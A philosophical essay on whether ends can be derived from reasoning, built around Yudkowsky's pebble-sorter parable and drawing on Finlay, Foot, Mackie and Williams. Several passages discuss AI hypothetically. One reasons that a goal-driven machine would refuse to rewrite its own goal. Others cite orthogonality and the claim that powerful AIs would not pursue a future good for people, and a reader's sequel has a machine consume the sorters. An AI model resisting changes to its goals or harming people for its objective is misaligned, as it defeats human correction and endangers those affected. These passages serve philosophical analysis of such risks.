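All three agents can agree on which numbers are prime, and anyone who disagrees is mistaken. They can also agree about plans. Suppose each has 91 pebbles and can make thirteen heaps of 7, seven heaps of 13, or one heap of 91. The prime-valuing agent scores these plans 13, 7 and 0, while the machine scores them 0, 0 and 1. It is still a fact that the first plan yields the most prime heaps, and the machine could reliably advise a sorter to choose it.

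The indifferent agent scores every plan 0, so learning that a number is prime can never affect its choice. Likewise, how well penicillin works makes no difference to a brother who doesn't care whether his sister lives.

(One point per heap is a simplification, because the sorters also think that larger correct heaps are better. If they cared only about the number of heaps, they should make forty-four heaps of 2 and one of 3. Arithmetic can't settle how much size should count against number.)

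The arithmetic doesn't support the claim that one ought to value prime heaps. A reader called Yvain made roughly the right distinction in the comments under the original post of *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*. Whether a heap meets the sorters' standard is no more relative or arbitrary than whether a number is prime, but there is no reason for them to have this standard rather than one that favours composite, even or perfect numbers. A normative realist, who thinks that some claims about value are true independently of anyone's attitudes, might add that some other standard really is the right one. The parable doesn't refute that view or give any reason to think that the right standard is the one favouring prime heaps.

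The Relativists and the majority each draw a bad inference from a true claim. The Relativists are right that a machine could want heaps of 8, but they infer that such a machine would be no more wrong about which heaps are correct than the sorters are. That is false if "correct" means what the sorters mean by it. Disagreement over 1,957 doesn't show that the question has no answer, because 1,957 is 19 × 103 and so isn't prime. The majority is right that 8 is incorrect, but infers that no intelligent machine would build a heap of 8. This doesn't follow, because knowing that 8 isn't prime will stop a machine only if it wants primes.

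The majority's historical evidence doesn't help either. It comes almost entirely from creatures that already make heaps, and greater intelligence helps them achieve a goal they already have. Fish are the exception, but their failure to sort pebbles comes more from lack of interest than from lack of ability.

One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that a superintelligent machine would easily work out that the sorters meant prime numbers, so if they told it to make "correct" heaps, it would never make one of 8. Another replied that the worry is that the machine might not care what the sorters wanted, though nobody doubts it would know.

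The same goes for the machine built to make heaps of 91. Suppose it has 9,191 pebbles. It can make 101 heaps of 91, or it can rewrite its goal and make 91 heaps of 101. The first plan scores 101 by the machine's present utility function, and the second scores 0. A machine that uses this function to evaluate a change of goals, as it does for everything else, will therefore keep its goal, even if it understands that 101 is prime and 91 is not.

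### How the sorters can be wrong about their own end

Biko and this machine both make heaps of 91, but only Biko is making a mistake. He wants to make the kind of heap every sorter wants, and he wrongly thinks a heap of 91 is one. If someone had shown him a heap of 7 next to a heap of 13, he would have learned something that mattered by his own standards. The machine could know from the start that 91 is 7 × 13 and still make heaps of 91.

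So an agent can be wrong about its own end, even if no end is better than any other. The sorters' value is more like a rule whose results they haven't worked out than a list they can read off by looking inward. They can apply the rule by feel to small heaps without knowing what it implies for a heap of 1,957.

A sorter can go wrong with such a rule in several ways. He might miscount, and think he has 89 pebbles (which is prime) when he has 91. He might also generalise badly. Suppose he concludes that the correct heaps above 5 are the ones that don't divide evenly into twos, threes or fives. That works for every heap up to 48, but fails at 49 and again at 91, so it could explain Biko's error. Many Bikonians presumably believed 91 was correct because they admired Biko, although on reflection they wouldn't think a leader's say-so makes a heap correct.

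Correcting mistakes like these can greatly change a sorter's behaviour, and may even feel to him like a change of values, but his value stays the same. Replacing it would mean getting him to care about heaps of 91 as such, or about something other than pebbles, and more arithmetic won't do that. A rough test is how he would react to the full facts. If he scatters his heap when he sees that 91 is 7 times 13, we have corrected a mistake. If he says he knows this and likes 91 anyway, then either he never shared the other sorters' value or he has since changed his own.

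Yudkowsky stipulates that the sorters share a standard. One commenter thought this made them a poor model of human beings, because better mathematics would end all the sorters' disagreements, while humans, in the commenter's view, have no common criterion of right and wrong, conscious or unconscious. That may be true of some disputes, but it is hard for the people in a dispute to tell. The war over 1,957 must also have looked like a clash of fundamental values until someone put 19 pebbles next to 103.

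Another reader wrote a sequel in which a researcher works out the sorters' exact standard for correct heaps and builds a machine to satisfy it. The machine starts turning the sorters' bodies into a heap of 300,007 pebbles. If correct heaps are their only terminal value, the sorters have no grounds to object, because they valued staying alive only as a means to sorting. A sorter who was horrified by this would have discovered another end he already had, perhaps his own survival.

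This gives a desire-based theorist more room to criticise people than one might expect. It also suggests how a derivation can seem to succeed when it hasn't. A good argument can persuade someone to give up an apparent end, and this may look like proof of what anyone ought to value. But if the argument worked as it did in the cases of the 19 and the 103, it relied on a standard that its audience already accepted, and it wouldn't work on Biko's machine, which doesn't accept that standard.

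### Is there an argument that would persuade every mind?

Most sorters assume that the facts about heaps would persuade any sufficiently intelligent mind. Some people hope the same is true of morality. Yudkowsky mentions the novelist John C. Wright, whose science fiction trilogy includes tens of pages on a morality that must persuade any AI. Yudkowsky says that he too hoped, in 1996, that an AI left free would arrive at virtue by itself. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, published a few weeks before the parable, he argues that for any argument, some possible mind would not accept it.

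Part of his case, which he also makes in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, rests on counting. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion ways to specify a mind in a trillion bits or less. A claim that *every* such mind does something has that many chances to be false, while a claim that *at least one* does it has that many chances to be true.

Counting alone can't settle the matter. "Every one of these minds has a specification shorter than two trillion bits" also has an enormous number of chances to be false, and it is true. Yudkowsky's other argument does most of the work:

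1. A mind is a physical system, so if it accepts an argument, something in its makeup causes it to do so.
2. Suppose that a certain transistor puts out +3 volts at the moment of acceptance.
3. We could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under that transistor. At the crucial moment a little gray man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, which indicates rejection.
4. So there is a possible mind that hears the same argument and doesn't accept it.

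A mind built to reject a particular argument breaks no laws of physics. For the argument to persuade that mind anyway, something that nobody built into it would have to stop the mechanism that rejects the argument. Yudkowsky concludes that whether an argument is compelling depends on the mind that processes it.

He thinks people resist this because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a core of reasonableness that reads over the mind's code and can hand it back if the code is unreasonable. But there is no separate reader, because the code is the mind. If you strip out every assumption in the hope of finding a neutral judge underneath, you end up with something like a rock, and you can't argue with a rock. (*Created Already In Motion* makes this last point with the help of Lewis Carroll's tortoise, who accepts the premises of an argument but won't take the step to its conclusion.)

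Yudkowsky allows that some arguments might still persuade every neurologically intact human being. We would learn something about human beings from this, but it wouldn't help with the sorters.

The argument shows only that a mind of a certain kind is possible, not that it is likely. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retell the parable in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with intelligent aliens who care about the exact number of stones in their nests. They argue that most evolved species would not choose homes with a large prime number of stones, because there are so many other things to want, and that most powerful AIs made by anything like current methods would likewise not choose a future full of happy, free people. The person who started the *iabied misc discussion thread* objected that the number of possible goals shows only that the target is narrow, and that we need further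 reasons to conclude that the builders will miss it. Another participant pointed out that possible minds needn't all be equally probable.

That objection matters for predictions about AI. But the sorters' assumption that every sufficiently intelligent mind would agree with them is still false if one such mind could disagree, even if nobody is likely to build it.

### Binding a mind without persuading it

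A Kantian can accept everything about the little gray man and still hold that the categorical imperative applies to every rational agent. Calling an argument compelling may mean that it will persuade everyone who hears it, or that it is *rationally binding*, so that nobody can reject its conclusion without contradicting something they are already committed to. The proof that 91 isn't prime binds anyone who accepts ordinary arithmetic. A sorter with a trapdoor in his head won't admit that 91 isn't prime, but his beliefs still contradict each other. Similarly, Kantians mean that every rational agent is committed to the categorical imperative, even if many are never convinced of it.

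Given this reply, a derivation no longer has to persuade the sorters, but it must show which of their own commitments binds them to give up pebbles. Biko was bound by arithmetic together with his wish for a correct heap. An agent that values only prime heaps has no obvious contradiction among its attitudes. Kantians think that being an agent at all brings further commitments, and those would have to be what binds the sorters.

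*No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013) points out that logic and science, like morality, cannot persuade every possible mind. Some possible minds reject modus ponens, the rule that "if A then B" and "A" together imply "B". Others expect whatever has happened most often to stop happening, and they keep using this method, though it always fails, because it has never worked before. Still others never learn from what they observe. For example, a mind might be certain that a monkey filled an urn with balls that each had an independent 1/4 chance of being red. After drawing three red balls in a row, it would still give the fourth a 1/4 chance of being red.

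Nobody thinks that logic is a matter of taste because some minds would reject it, or that the age of the Earth depends on whether every possible creationist could be persuaded. So the mere fact that some mind would reject every moral argument can't show that morality is subjective. It can't show that morality is objective either, and the comparison doesn't help someone who wants to derive a particular end.

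A popular comment on the 2013 post argued that the post had missed what bothers people. They want an argument that would persuade any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind, not one that would persuade a rock. Physics seems to have such arguments, since all such minds would presumably arrive at something close to relativity and quantum mechanics. But an equally sane and intelligent paperclip maximiser (an imagined AI that values only paperclips) would not come to value beauty or justice.

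Another reader worried that if "sane" just means "reasons as we do", all sane minds agree with us by definition. To avoid this, a third proposed defining a sane mind as one that tends to draw true conclusions from many different bodies of evidence. Someone then asked whether this definition makes the paperclip maximiser less sane, because it misses the truth about morality. The reply was that the maximiser can know what is moral without caring about it.

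The real difference between the two cases is that the creationist has a false belief about the Earth, even if nobody can talk them out of it, while the sorters could believe every truth about human morality and still go on sorting pebbles. A value-based theorist will say that the sorters are then ignoring reasons they have, and a desire-based theorist will deny that there are any such reasons. Neither the little gray man nor the comparison with logic shows which theorist is right.

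### Would rational sorters come to see their goal as pointless?

Some people doubt that the sorters could think clearly about their lives and go on sorting. Humans sometimes collect stamps for years and then decide it was a waste of time. The objection is that a rational sorter would likewise look for a non-arbitrary reason to make prime heaps, fail to find one, and stop.

The stamp collector can weigh stamps against other things he values, such as money, friends and free evenings. Yudkowsky stipulates that the sorters value only correct heaps for their own sake. If a sorter asks whether to give up sorting, he can judge only by how many correct heaps would result, and by that standard giving up is a terrible idea. In the discussion *seq rerun the bedrock of morality arbitrary*, one reader argued that by the sorters' own standard it would also be wrong to exchange their values for human ones,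 or even for an objective morality if there is one.

The objector could reply that a rational being must care about having good reasons, in addition to its other ends. That would make the criticism possible, but it adds a substantial premise about rationality, and the objector would still have to show that the sorters lack good reasons for making prime heaps. Or the objector could predict that real creatures with messy minds would drift away from sorting, much as people's interests change between the ages of five and sixty. They might, but a blow to the head might also make a sorter lose interest in pebbles, so a change of values isn't in itself the correction of a mistake.

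Readers of the parable disagreed about what understanding would do to the sorters. One guessed that many of them would feel the bottom had fallen out of their civilisation if they learned that "correct" just meant "prime". Another thought they would be delighted, because they could stop fighting and calculate. The second guess fits the story better, since the sorters want to have correct heaps, and wondering which heaps are correct is only a means to that. Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar view of their nest-building aliens in *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to their book. They hold that the aliens are not confused, and that becoming smarter would not make them realise they should care about something else. (This is an instance of the orthogonality thesis, according to which almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.)

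Another attempt to separate the sorters' values from ours appeals to usefulness. A participant in the same discussion argued that well-being and cooperation are not arbitrary as prime heaps are, because achieving them makes you better able to achieve more of them, whereas a prime heap doesn't help you make more heaps. Others replied that a clever paperclip maximiser would agree that cooperation is a good move, because it leads to more paperclips. The sorters could likewise value cooperation because it produces heaps, and drop it wherever it stopped doing so.

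The February 2026 forum post *Are (sentient) pebblesorters possible?* observes that a knife is good if you want a knife and bad if you want a cup. It infers that what matters most to us is wanting or valuing itself, while our more specific values change over time. The author then doubts whether a being with a single fixed terminal value, such as correct heaps, could be sentient, and asks what would make that value good.

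The post got a negative score, and the replies didn't address its question. One reader said it was hard to engage with because it tangled so many claims together, but the claims can be separated. Even if valuing is what matters most, the sorters already do plenty of it, so this gives them no reason to value anything other than heaps. Their opinions about particular heaps also change, as the history of 91 shows, while the underlying standard stays fixed. And the post contains no argument that a being capable of experience couldn't have such a fixed standard. Such an argument would limit which minds can be sentient, but a non-sentient machine could still pursue prime heaps, and we would still need to ask whether it had any reason to stop.

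## Building the goal into the meaning of "should"

None of the arguments so far gives the pebble-sorters a reason to want anything but correct heaps. But we may not need to argue from an instrumental "should" to an unconditional one, because the unconditional one may itself be instrumental. When someone tells a torturer that he ought to stop and mentions no goal, the sentence may still depend on a goal that the speaker has left out, or that is part of what "ought" means. The sentence could then be true in the same unmysterious way as "you should leave by 8:55".

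### "Ought" as a claim about chances

Finlay (2008) proposes in *Oughts and ends* that every normative "ought" works this way. He attacks the instrumental principle as a rule that people could follow or break, but he thinks many particular claims about means are plainly true.

He first replaces "if you want" with "in order that", because "If you want to smoke a cigarette, you ought to chew gum" has the first form even though chewing gum isn't a way to smoke. Suppose the police are after Max. "In order that Max gets away, he ought to mingle with the crowd" can be true even if Max would rather go to prison. It is also compatible with "In order to be arrested, Max ought not to mingle with the crowd", and with his having a moral duty to surrender. So we can't infer an unqualified "Max ought to mingle with the crowd" from the first claim and the fact that he wants to escape.

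What does "ought" itself contribute? Finlay points to a use of the word that has nothing to do with norms. "It ought to rain tomorrow" means, roughly, that rain is more likely than the alternative. He thinks this is the same "ought", and that adding an end gives the instrumental one:

"In order that *e*, it ought to be the case that *p*" means that, given the circumstances and given that *e* comes about, *p* is more likely than any relevant alternative.

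This looks backwards. When we choose a means, we want to know how likely the end is given the action, not how likely the action is given the end. One of Finlay's own sentences shows how he deals with this: "Grover ought to brush his teeth more often." Suppose the unstated end is that Grover preserves his health, and he has three options, with the chances in the middle column.

| Option | Chance of health if he takes it | Chance that he took it, given health |
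|---|---|---|
| Brush more often | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Carry on as now | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| Stop brushing | 0.2 | 0.125 |

The right-hand column comes from Bayes' rule:

P(option | health) = P(health | option) × P(option) / P(health)

Suppose Grover is lazy, so that P(option) is 95 per cent for carrying on as now. Then even if we learn that he stayed healthy, he most likely carried on as now, and the definition would imply that he ought to do so. Finlay therefore ignores information about which option the agent is likely to choose and treats all the options as equally likely beforehand. With P(option) at 1/3 in every row, the right-hand column ranks the options in the same order as the middle one. Brushing more comes first, so the sentence is true.

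The definition contains no normative words, as long as "likely" and "relevant" aren't normative themselves. Hume asked how an "ought" could follow from claims about what is the case, and if Finlay is right, the "ought" in this example follows from such claims, in this case facts about teeth.

This analysis may seem to leave something out, because "Brushing more is Grover's best chance of staying healthy" sounds like a description, whereas "Grover ought to brush more" sounds like advice. Finlay replies that we can't infer what a sentence means from what people use it to do. Telling people about their chances is a good way to advise them if they care about the outcome.

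A harder problem is that reliability isn't all we look for in a means. Max's surest way of evading arrest might be to kill himself. Finlay says that the speaker presumably means evading arrest *unharmed*, or isn't counting suicide among the relevant alternatives. Evers, in *Subjectivist Theories of Normative Language*, raises further difficulties about judgments involving several ends, but still considers Finlay's theory the best account of normative language for anyone who thinks there are no objective normative facts.

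### Where the end goes in a moral judgment

Suppose that Grover doesn't care about his health. If Max had no thought of escaping, we would stop telling him to mingle with the crowd, but many of us would go on telling Grover to brush his teeth. This kind of persistence led Foot and others to treat the moral "should" as different from the traveller's.

Finlay explains the difference by how conversation works, without changing the meaning of "ought". We can normally omit an end only when our listeners can tell which one we have in mind, and by default it is an end that everyone present cares about. So a speaker who omits an end that the listener obviously doesn't share is talking as if the listener shared it. A parent who announces "In this family, we do not belch at the dinner table!" does something similar. The statement is false as a description, because someone just belched, but everyone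 at the table understands it as a demand. Likewise, when we tell Grover that he ought to brush his teeth, we make a claim about his chances of staying healthy and also express a demand that he care about them.

This works well enough for brushing teeth, where we can name a further end, but it is less satisfying for ultimate ends. If nobody ought to make innocent people suffer, what further end does that serve? Finlay speculates that the end may be the same thing again, so that the full claim is "In order that nobody makes innocent people suffer, nobody ought to make innocent people suffer." That is a tautology, but we do use tautologies to make a point ("it ain't over till it's over"), and the point of this one would be to demand that nobody make innocent people suffer.

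A derivation is supposed to establish claims about ultimate ends, so it matters a good deal that Finlay's analysis makes them tautologies. The sorters have their own tautology, "In order that all heaps be prime, all heaps ought to be prime." On this analysis, it is as true as the sentence about suffering, and the two differ only in who is demanding what.

Finlay concedes that he has shown only that "ought" *could* work like this. When most people condemn torture, they don't think they are talking about what would promote some unspoken end. He answers, correctly, that people can be wrong about what their own words mean, but that alone is not evidence that they are wrong here.

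### Whether any "ought" is free of ends

Finlay denies that there is an "ought simpliciter", an "ought" that isn't relative to any end. Many philosophers believe there is one, and the best reason for believing in it is that we seem to need it when our ends conflict. If Max hesitates between staying free and doing his duty, "what ought I to do?" can't just mean "what would keep me free?", or he would already know the answer.

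Finlay thinks Max is usually consulting some other end, such as choosing the option he will regret least. If Max asks what he ought to do "all things considered", the "things" may be facts about his situation or all his own ends, so the phrase doesn't commit him to an "ought" above all ends.

But an agent may have no other ends to appeal to. In Greek myth, Cepheus must sacrifice either his kingdom or his daughter Andromeda. Suppose he cares about nothing else and asks which he ought to choose. His question seems sensible and serious. Finlay's view implies that it isn't an intelligible normative question, and he accepts this. He adds that a mind with only two ends is barely recognisable as human, so we shouldn't trust our intuitions about it much. Cepheus can still decide what he *will* do. Finlay argues that we need this ability anyway, because someone with two equally good options can't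 choose between them by working out which one he ought to take.

The question "Ought I to have this end, whatever I now want?" has the same form as Cepheus's. Finlay can answer it relative to some further end, but if nobody supplies one, he has to treat it as a request for a decision rather than for information. I suspect most people will find this the hardest part of the theory to accept.

### One fixed standard for human beings

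Yudkowsky's August 2008 account differs from Finlay's theory, in which the end behind an "ought" can change from one sentence to the next. Yudkowsky holds that "should", as humans use it in moral talk, always refers to the same standard. That standard concerns sentient lives, fairness, mercy, laughter and much else, and he doesn't claim to know all of it.

The sorters' word refers to something else, so he writes it with a prefix, as "p-should". Faced with a heap of 38, a sorter p-should divide it into two heaps of 19, and to a sorter nothing could be more p-important. It doesn't follow that anyone *should* do so. Music is p-pointless, since it doesn't help to sort pebbles, but that doesn't make it pointless. (Readers often write "h-should" and "h-right" for the human versions, to keep things even.)

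Yudkowsky denies that this makes him a relativist. He thinks humans really are better than the sorters, because we care about sentient lives and they don't. He also accepts that the sorters are p-better than us. If someone asks why we should do what is right and not what is p-right, he answers that the word "should" in the question already refers to our standard.

"Right" also doesn't mean "whatever human beings happen to value". If a drug in the water supply made everyone care only about sorting pebbles into prime heaps, sorting pebbles still wouldn't become right in our current sense of the word, but nobody would care about what is right anymore. Philosophers call such a term a rigid designator, because it picks out the same thing even when we use it to talk about imaginary situations.

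Several of Yudkowsky's readers were unconvinced. One pointed out that his whole case would read just as well with the sorters' notions in place of ours. This is correct, and Yudkowsky had said so himself: a sorter would p-conclude that its own standard is p-right. He doesn't think the symmetry is a reason for doubt, because a sorter's p-conclusion isn't about whether anything is right. But he hasn't offered an argument for preferring our standard that doesn't start from that standard. A reader in *seq rerun the bedrock of morality arbitrary* introduced a third term, "o-right", for what is objectively right, and observed that being h-right or p-right doesn't show that something is o-right. The same reader would rather stay h-right than find out that o-right was very different. Yudkowsky's defenders can fairly ask what "o-right" is supposed to mean.

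It is also unclear whether all human beings share one standard. Much of the appeal of Yudkowsky's view comes from the idea that people would largely agree if they knew more and thought faster. Readers complained that he had never really argued for this, and brought up psychopaths and people with a strong desire for revenge as counterexamples. If the idea is false, "should" would mean different things to different people, much as it does to us and the sorters, and Yudkowsky would have to treat some moral arguments between neighbours as misunderstandings about what the word means.

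Wei Dai, a contributor to the same forum, suggested a looser account, in which people who say that something should be done usually mean that it is better by a standard that they and their listeners share and are motivated by. Sometimes, though, a speaker uses the word to instil such a standard in someone open to it, such as a child. One of Wei Dai's examples is "We should kill that police informer and dump his body in the river." Gangsters who say this understand each other, and it is hard to believe that they are making a claim about fairness and mercy. Wei Dai's account fits the gangsters better than Yudkowsky's does, but it has more trouble with the sorters, because a human and a sorter share no standard for the word to refer to.

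### An argument over a heap of 8

Suppose a girl has left a heap of 8 pebbles on her dog's grave. A visiting sorter who has learned English says, "This heap should be scattered." The girl's father says, "This heap should stay as it is." We can evaluate each sentence by both standards.

| Sentence | By the sorters' standard | By the father's standard |
|---|---|---|
| "This heap should be scattered." | True | False |
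| "This heap should stay as it is." | False | True |

Both can accept everything in the table, including that 8 is 2 × 4, that scattering the heap would upset the girl, that the heap p-should be scattered, and that it h-should stay. On Yudkowsky's view, then, the two sentences don't contradict each other, and the sorter has merely translated its own word badly. Finlay gets much the same result by filling in a different end for each sentence. In order that there be no incorrect heaps, someone ought to scatter it, and in order that the girl not be upset, nobody ought to.

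Yet they certainly seem to disagree. R. M. Hare used a similar case, which Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call famous in metaethics. A missionary lands on an island of cannibals. They use "good" as a general word of praise, as he does, but they apply it to quite different people and actions. If each side's "good" meant whatever meets that side's standard, they would be like an American who says that football players wear helmets and an Englishman who says that they don't. Those two can clear up the confusion by explaining what they mean by "football", but explaining what each side means by "good" won't settle anything between the missionary and the cannibals.

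Yudkowsky can reply that two sides can conflict here without disagreeing. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, however cruel, but it has no opinion about what is good. The sorter does have opinions, but they are correct opinions about p-rightness.

Finlay wants to keep the word "disagreement", so he looks for disagreement outside the meanings of the sentences. *The Pragmatics of Normative Disagreement* extends this approach to people who prefer different ultimate ends, and explains their dispute by inconsistent preferences rather than inconsistent beliefs. The father wants the heap left alone, the sorter wants it scattered, and by leaving their ends unstated, each demands that the other go along. Another approach holds that they are arguing about how to use the word "should". Finlay's *Disagreement Lost and Found* compares the two approaches and tentatively favours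 the one based on attitudes.

He has some evidence that not all disagreement is contradiction. Contradiction is always mutual, but sometimes A seems to disagree with B when B doesn't seem to disagree with A. In disputes between people with different basic norms, speakers also often stress their words in ways that linguists associate with conflicts over something other than content.

The approach based on attitudes also seems more natural in the case of the grave. If the father let the sorter have the English word "should", the sorter would still reach for the pebbles. However, a clash of preferences is not much of a disagreement. If that is all that separates them, each can resist the other without either being mistaken.

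One of Yudkowsky's readers thought the whole point of morality was to arbitrate between groups with different interests, and that without this the outcome would depend on who had the bigger guns. Another reader replied that it isn't h-right to destroy or reprogram the sorters, so we wouldn't do it. This gives us a reason to leave the sorters in peace, but it gives them no reason to do the same.

Finlay can at least say that arguments like the one at the grave are rare. People who argue with racists usually try to show that other races are no different in any way that matters, which assumes the racist already accepts some moral premise about people like himself. Many of us wouldn't bother to argue with someone who shared none of our concerns. That seems right about human life, but it leaves open what the father could truthfully say that would make the sorter wrong.

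### Mackie and what ordinary speakers claim

Mackie grants that things can truly be good or bad by a given standard, including a moral one, but he thinks ordinary people mean more than that by moral talk. LibreTexts' *Cognitivist and Anti Realist Theory One (Moral Error Theory)* quotes him as saying that most people who make moral judgments implicitly claim to be pointing to "something objectively prescriptive", and that these claims are all false. By "prescriptive" he means action-guiding. In *Inventing Right and Wrong*, Mackie says that European moral philosophy has treated values as both objective and action-guiding ever since Plato.

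On this view, the father and the sorter do contradict each other. Each claims that the world itself requires something of both of them, and both claims are false because the world requires nothing. This is called an error theory. Mackie may not have held it in so blunt a form. Lossau notes in *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms* that Mackie's book opens by denying that there are objective values, not that moral statements can be true, and that Mackie never makes the second denial without qualification.

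Finlay, who began as an error theorist, now agrees with Mackie about what the world is like but disagrees about what moral words mean. He compares moral talk to talk about motion. An ancient sailor who watches one ship drift past another at anchor might say that the first has moved and the second has stayed still. The sailor may believe that motion is absolute. Things move only relative to something else, but what he said about the ships is still true. In the same way, people could be mistaken about the authority of morality and still be right that murder is wrong.

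Joyce, who defends the error theory, thinks that morality is more like witchcraft. The whole point of calling a woman a witch was to say that she had supernatural powers, so once we stop believing in those powers, we can't go on calling some women witches. If people became convinced that morality has no authority over someone who doesn't care about it, many would presumably still call murder wrong, which favours Finlay. But nothing in his defence restores that authority. A review of his later book, *Confusion of Tongues*, in The Philosophers' Magazine makes the related point that an adjustment allowing ordinary moral judgments to be objectively true may leave them without practical authority.

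### "But he ought to care"

Foot had already described a morality of this sort in 1972, when she compared moral rules with etiquette. She also considered what happens when we apply "ought" to ends themselves. Isn't it true that a man who has never cared about suffering or injustice *ought* to care?

Foot answers that "He ought to care" is a correct use of the moral "ought", and that someone who rejects all talk of the binding force of morality can accept it. But she doesn't think the fact that a man ought to have an end is in itself a reason for him to adopt it. A good man already cares about suffering, and not because he ought to. An amoral man may deny that he has any reason to care. He could be mistaken, since selfishness may spoil his own life as well as other people's, but saying "ought" more emphatically doesn't show that he is. Foot thinks that people who rely on the emphasis are trying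 to give the word "a magic force".

She suspects that the force we feel comes from how strictly we were taught. A person can feel as if he is falling without believing he is moving downwards, and he can likewise feel that he *has* to do something when there is no special sense in which he has to. Some worry that morality would collapse without this feeling, and in reply she mentions the people of Leningrad. They held out through a terrible siege even though only their fellow citizens' loyalty, which nothing guaranteed, protected them from the Germans.

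An "ought" can therefore be true, apply to the sorters whatever they want, and even be about what they should value. Whether it is objective depends partly on how the word is defined. Evers reserves "objective" for normative facts that don't depend on any variable human ends, rules or attitudes, and so counts Finlay's theory as subjectivist. Yudkowsky's standard doesn't vary, so he has a better claim to the word than Finlay, but by the same test the facts about what is p-right are objective too.

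We can test the proposal on ourselves. Whatever our opinions, we p-should care only about correct heaps, yet hardly anyone who learns this will feel they have gained a reason to start sorting. The sorters can say the same about our "should". If the cases differ because people's lives really matter and the number of pebbles in a heap doesn't, then the sorters' reason comes from the value of those lives, not from the meaning of a word.

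## Whether an agent's reasons are fixed by its own utility function

A value-based theorist thinks the sorters have a reason to care about human lives even if nothing they want depends on it. The most direct way to reject this is to say that all reasons are relative to an agent's own desires or, in the language of decision theory, its utility function. On that view, a sorter has a reason to keep a human alive if and only if this will lead to more correct heaps. An argument from means to ends could then succeed only by appealing to something that every agent already wants.

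Talk of utility functions makes this view sound like a result in mathematics. It is a philosophical claim, and decision theory doesn't contain it.

### What a utility function represents

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility. If an agent can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences, and meets two further conditions on how it treats probabilities, then we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

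Many utility functions can represent the same agent's preferences. If a function *u* represents them, so does any function *v* = *au* + *b* in which *a* is positive, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way.

For example, suppose a sorter can end up with a heap of 101, a heap of 7 or a heap of 8, and prefers them in that order. It is indifferent between getting the heap of 7 for certain and taking a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the 101 and a 60 per cent chance of the 8. Both of these functions represent its preferences:

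| Outcome | *u* | *v* = 50*u* + 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Heap of 101 | 1 | 60 |
| Heap of 7 | 0.4 | 30 |
| Heap of 8 | 0 | 10 |

If the sorter can choose between a guaranteed 7 and a coin toss between the 101 and the 8, *u* assigns 0.5 to the toss and 0.4 to the 7, while *v* assigns them 35 and 30. The sorter takes the toss under either function, and the two functions rank all other gambles the same way too.

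The two functions differ on whether a heap of 8 is worth nothing, and on whether a heap of 101 is worth two and a half times as much as a heap of 7 or only twice as much. The sorter's preferences don't settle these questions. In both functions, the increase in value from a heap of 8 to a heap of 7 is 40 per cent of the increase from a heap of 8 to a heap of 101, a figure that comes directly from the gamble.

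So the numbers record preferences that the sorter already has. We give the heap of 101 the higher number because the sorter prefers it. An agent that preferred the heap of 8 would have a utility function too, and so would one that preferred a massacre to any heap. "This maximises your expected utility" implies "this is what you have most reason to do" only if we add the claim that your reasons come from your preferences.

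That claim is also not very definite until we know which preferences count.

### Present desires and future pain

On the simplest version of this view, an agent's reasons depend only on what it wants now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) calls this the Humean Theory of Reasons, though it notes that Hume may not have held it. According to the theory, someone has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve a desire she has, and that desire is the source of the reason.

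The theory has awkward results even for people who don't worry much about morality. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes a young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff without a rope. He could end up in a wheelchair, cursing his younger self, but at the moment he doesn't care. If only present desires count, his future pain gives him no reason to step back. Derek Parfit thought this was a serious weakness in desire-based theories, because he believed we always have a reason to avoid future agony.

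David Sobel, who himself bases reasons on desires, tries to avoid this result with a transfer principle, which says that if you will later have a reason to get something, you now have a reason to help your later self get it. The mountaineer will certainly want his agony to stop when he is in it, so he has a reason to be careful today. Sobel defends the principle by saying that following it serves one's concerns. Shemmer objects that this assumes a person's future concerns already count, which is the point at issue. The principle can also be too demanding. Suppose a scholar will one day lose all her intellectual interests and want only to get rich. She doesn't see the attraction of that life, and it's hard to believe she must start working towards it now.

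Someone who thinks reasons are relative to a utility function therefore has to choose between today's function and next year's. Decision theory doesn't settle that choice, because each function represents a consistent set of preferences.

### Williams on where deliberation can lead

Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1979), also starts from a person's current motivations, but he considers how deliberation could change them. He calls all of a person's motivations together their "subjective motivational set", or *S*. It includes desires, loyalties, emotional reactions, habits of evaluation and long-term projects, many of which aren't selfish. A person has an "internal" reason to do something only if sound deliberation could take them from *S* to being motivated to do it.

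False beliefs don't create reasons of this kind, so the drinker who mistakes petrol for gin (Williams's example) has no reason to drink the petrol. People can also have reasons they don't know about, either because they are missing a fact or because they don't know everything in their *S*.

Deliberation also involves much more than finding means. Someone may work out how to fit two projects into one week, decide which of them matters more, or settle what would make an evening entertaining. Imagining an outcome in detail can create a desire for it or destroy one. Williams accepts that no sharp boundary separates this sort of thinking from inspiration or conversion. So he thinks people can acquire new ends by deliberating, provided they start from something that already moves them.

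Suppose a man needs medicine but shows no interest in taking it. Williams concludes that if this isn't due to a false belief, and no deliberation would change his mind, the man has no internal reason to take it. He adds that we can seldom know that these conditions hold. When we insist that such a man has a reason to take his medicine, we may be thinking that at some level he must want to be well.

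In other cases we clearly aren't thinking anything of the kind. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family press him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If his relatives told him that there was a reason for him to enlist, they wouldn't withdraw the claim on learning that nothing in his *S* could lead him to do so. They would mean that he has an "external" reason, one that holds whatever his motivations are. Williams argues that he can't have one:

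1. If something is a reason for an action, someone must be able to act for that reason, and it must then help to explain the action.
2. An external reason would hold even while Owen had no motivation to enlist. So it couldn't explain his enlisting by itself, though his coming to believe in it might.
3. It isn't enough for Owen to come to believe in it because of a moving speech. He must acquire the belief, and the motivation that goes with it, by deliberating correctly.
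4. But he needs some motivation to deliberate from. If one of his existing motivations would lead him to enlist, then he had an internal reason all along. If none would, he has nowhere to start.

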